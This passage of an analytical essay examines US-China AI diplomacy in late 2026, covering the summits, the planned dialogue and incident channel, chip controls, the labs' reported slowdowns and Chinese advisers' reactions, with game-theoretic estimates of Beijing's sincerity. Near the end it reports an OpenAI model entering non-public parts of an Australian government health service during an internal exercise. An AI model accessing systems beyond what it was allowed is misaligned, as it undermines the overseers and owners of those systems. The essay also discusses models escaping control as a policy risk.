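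The governments then announced a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for telling each other about incidents. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes their texts side by side, and they are nearly identical apart from the name of the technology. The White House wrote "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI in general, and said both sides had agreed to use it, but China's text uses "AI" throughout. The White House expected the next exchange "by November 2026", while Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) said it would take place in November. Two days later China called the dialogue an "important pathway" for advancing AI, according to The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI* (2026).

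Bessent described the American plans in a speech on 10 November. He expected the two sides to exchange practices for testing advanced models before release and for "keeping human judgment firmly in command" (ChinaTechNews, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). The plans included no commitment to slow development, according to *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026), from the same outlet.

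Six days after that speech, Washington tightened its controls on advanced AI chips, including those in overseas data centres where Chinese companies rent computing power. In his September essay, Amodei had asked for action on this kind of remote access. There is no sign that the essay caused the new rule, but a reader in Beijing would have noticed that Washington had adopted some of his proposals aimed at China and none of those aimed at American laboratories.

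Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump said afterwards that they thought it good to have "at least minimum guardrails", but that they "didn't get into the definition". The same day, he said he opposed strong regulation and would not allow it. In Xinhua's Chinese readout, Xi called on the two countries to strengthen communication and coordination, guard against AI safety risks and keep AI under human control. This sentence comes at the end of Xi's remarks, after Taiwan, trade, drugs, migrants and telephone fraud. It contains the older phrase about control but not the newer one, "loss of control". Readouts omit things, as January's did, so this is only slight evidence that Xi had stopped using the newer phrase.

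After returning home, Bessent made a larger claim, that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). The Chinese readout doesn't mention military AI. Perhaps Xi agreed to this and Xinhua left it out, or perhaps Bessent took Xi's general line about human control to cover military decisions. More than a week after the summit, neither side had explained how the understanding would work, according to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026).

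### Did the November round take place?

It is unclear whether the separate round of AI talks took place in November. On 8 October a journalist asked the foreign ministry when the round would be held and whether senior officials would attend. The spokesperson, Mao Ning, referred the question to the responsible department (华尔街见闻, Wallstreetcn). On 17 November the governments still had not announced a date (EconoTimes, *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*, 2026). A week later, the Chinese outlet Caixin still described the round as due that month, in a caption to Abiri (2026), *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* ("The US-China AI dialogue: what to discuss next").

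The leaders' conversation in Shenzhen advanced the dialogue in a loose sense, and either government could say it counted. But it produced no published testing standard, list of reportable incidents or date for further talks. If the officials never met, both governments missed a deadline they had set themselves two months earlier. That would be a bad sign for the dialogue, though outsiders would have trouble telling which side was responsible.

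### The advisers in Hong Kong

On 30 November Amodei and Altman published new essays, this time saying their companies had already slowed some work. Anthropic had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, to January 2027, partly to fix more than 18,000 internal security issues. Altman said OpenAI had slowed development "at a real competitive cost". These details come from *China's AI Experts Reject US Calls to Slow Frontier Research* (Faisal, 2026), which also relays a South China Morning Post report on how Chinese advisers responded.

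A company gives up more by delaying training than by publishing an essay, so Ma's prediction in September had begun to look too strong. But Beijing had only the companies' word that they had delayed. A company might also postpone training because its security needed repair, and six weeks is little to give up for a good reputation. Foreign inspectors would have made the delay much better evidence, for the same reason that they would make a Chinese pause more convincing to Washington.

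Two days after the essays appeared, Chinese advisers discussed them at a forum in Hong Kong. Gao Wen, who directs Peng Cheng Laboratory in Shenzhen and sits on a national advisory committee on AI, said, "Development is paramount." Gong Ke, who heads a Chinese institute for AI strategy, wanted evidence and market forces to determine the pace. He proposed treating AI like civil aviation, with strict safety requirements and continued innovation.

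Gao's position has changed less than it sounds. He co-wrote the 2021 paper that warned of catastrophe from self-improving AI, and in Hong Kong he still accepted restrictions on systems that could exceed their original design or change their own objectives. That is close to what Western researchers mean by loss of control, and the panellists agreed that the industry was already dealing with AI that helps to build its successors. Gao and Amodei therefore disagreed mainly about whether to slow all of the most advanced work or only work on systems that show certain dangers.

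Xue Lan, who moderated the panel, warned that the narrower approach had a weakness because companies might not know in advance when one of their models would exceed the limits they had set. If Xue is right, officials may not learn that a system belongs in Gao's restricted class until someone has built it.

### Why the refusal is weak evidence

Leaders had good reasons to reject the September proposal whether or not they worried about losing control of AI, so these events do not prove that Xi's talk of that risk was empty.

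In the earlier assurance game, China's payoff was 4 from joint restraint and 2 from a joint race. If joining the slowdown also meant accepting chip controls that lowered China's payoff by 3, restraint would yield only 1, and even a frightened Beijing would race. If China expected the controls whether it joined or not, they wouldn't directly affect this comparison, but they would still be a sign that Washington meant to widen its lead while China held back. Qi cites a Stanford estimate that the best American and Chinese models were only 2.7% apart in performance. An equal slowdown would therefore have preserved a small American lead, and the chip controls might have turned it into a large one.

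No one with the power to restrain the American laboratories had made an offer either. In the assurance game, China should hold back only if it sees at least a two-thirds chance that the United States will too. Trump and the speaker of the House opposed a slowdown, so a sensible Chinese official, however worried, would have put the chance far lower.

The next table compares the proposal with a hypothetical one in which both governments slow down under inspection and the chip rules stay as they are. It again starts from a 30% chance that China's leaders are seriously concerned. The values in the first two rows are invented.

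| | Slowdown with tighter chip controls | Inspected slowdown without them |
|---|---|---|
| Concerned leaders refuse | 90% | 40% |
| Unconcerned leaders refuse | 97% | 90% |
| Belief that leaders are concerned, after a refusal | 28% | 16% |
| Belief that leaders are concerned, after an acceptance | 59% | 72% |

If Beijing refuses the first offer, the outsider's estimate barely changes, but if it refuses the second, the estimate falls by nearly half. Inspection matters as well as the chip rules, because without it a Beijing unconcerned about AI risk might accept the offer, cheat and catch up. Even a refusal of the second offer would leave some doubt, since a secretive government may dislike foreign inspectors however much it fears AI.

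The Hong Kong remarks may be slightly better evidence than the September replies. Faisal describes the new essays as proposing American safeguards, such as a wait of 60 to 90 days before companies deploy new capabilities, and doesn't mention chip controls. Gao also objected to slowing development itself, not only to American motives. But Washington had tightened the chip rules two weeks earlier, and the speakers were advisers who could not accept or refuse anything for the government.

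### How each explanation fared

The autumn's events fit several explanations of Xi's words at once.

| Explanation | What an outsider would have expected | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Babbling | Xi repeats reassuring words, and Washington acts as if he hadn't | He repeated them at both summits, and Washington tightened chip controls three days before the second |
| Partly shared interests | Vague agreement on common dangers, but none on who should hold back | The governments agreed on talks and an incident channel, but not on the pace of development |
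| Rhetorical entrapment | Critics use Xi's words against Beijing, which must change course or find a reply | Beijing questioned the motives of those who wanted a slowdown |
| Socialisation | Experts with long foreign contacts sound more worried than others | Xue was more cautious than Gao or Gong |
| Fixed formulations | Chinese officials keep to approved wording | Xi kept "under human control", and Chinese texts kept "AI" |

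The babbling account, in which costless statements carry no information, fits the events of autumn 2026 well. But if Beijing talked about AI risk mainly to slow its rivals, it missed an easy chance to do that. It could have praised the American companies, condemned the chip controls and promised nothing itself.

The September agreement to open a communication channel looks like what the theory of partly shared interests predicts, since neither government wants to mistake the other's runaway model for a deliberate attack. But Trump agreed to the channel even though he had repeatedly dismissed the idea that AI might threaten humanity, according to ChinaTechNews' *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026). A government evidently doesn't have to fear catastrophe to want a warning of accidents, so China's agreement is little evidence that Xi fears catastrophe.

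The autumn was hardly a fair test of entrapment. The best-known advocate of a slowdown ran a company that competes with Chinese open-source models, as Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University pointed out, so Beijing could attack the advocate instead of the proposal. Meanwhile, the Global Times was trying to hold Anthropic to its own words. By late November the company had at least reported a delay, but nothing suggests that Chinese criticism was the reason.

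The only evidence for socialisation is the tone of one person, Xue. He took part in the scientists' dialogue in Venice, but he had studied emergencies and AI ethics before that and may have worried about AI anyway. Xiao works at the Tsinghua institute that Xue leads, and her comment on Amodei was about commercial rivalry. Years of foreign contact may make experts more worried about AI without making them trust an American company's solution.

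Knowing China's official formulations was the best way to predict what it would say. Even after the White House announced that both sides would use "super intelligence", the Chinese readout from Shenzhen used the term only when reporting Trump's words. But even someone who predicted every phrase correctly would not have known whether Beijing would accept a slowdown on better terms.

### What the incident channel could add

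A government gives up little by agreeing to a channel, so the agreement is about as informative as China's signature on the Bletchley Declaration. Using the channel would be more informative, because a government that reports an escaped model admits a failure to its main rival and may reveal how capable the model is. A government that took the danger seriously would be more willing to accept these disadvantages, especially if its rival could help to contain the damage.

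If a concerned government would report half of its serious incidents and an unconcerned one a tenth, one report would raise the estimated probability that China's leaders are concerned from 30% to 68%. If a serious incident has a 10% chance of happening in a given year, a year without a report would lower that probability only to 29%, because there was probably nothing to report. American officials would learn of a report before anyone else, since governments may keep such messages secret.

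The channel can't work this way until both sides agree on what to report. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, found it unclear which incidents would qualify. EconoTimes adds that the governments haven't said publicly who would staff the channel or what should happen after an alert. It also describes a June 2026 case in which an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian government health statistics service during an internal exercise. An American official couldn't tell from anything the two governments have published whether to inform Beijing of such a case.

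Some people on the Chinese side have thought about the problem in detail. In early October 玉渊谭天's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* ("What the US and China will discuss in November's AI dialogue"), a commentary from an account linked to the state broadcaster, cited a person involved in the Chinese negotiations who said that time had been short in September, so the governments planned to take up specific problems in November. The commentary proposes that they decide which model behaviour counts as serious loss of control, how quickly each must report it, what information to share and what to do if one side fails to report. Written in Chinese, it uses "loss of control" to mean models that escape, not rumours or politically unwelcome content. If the Chinese government accepted those terms, Washington would have a way to catch it breaking them, so a leadership unconcerned about AI risk would have more reason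 to refuse.
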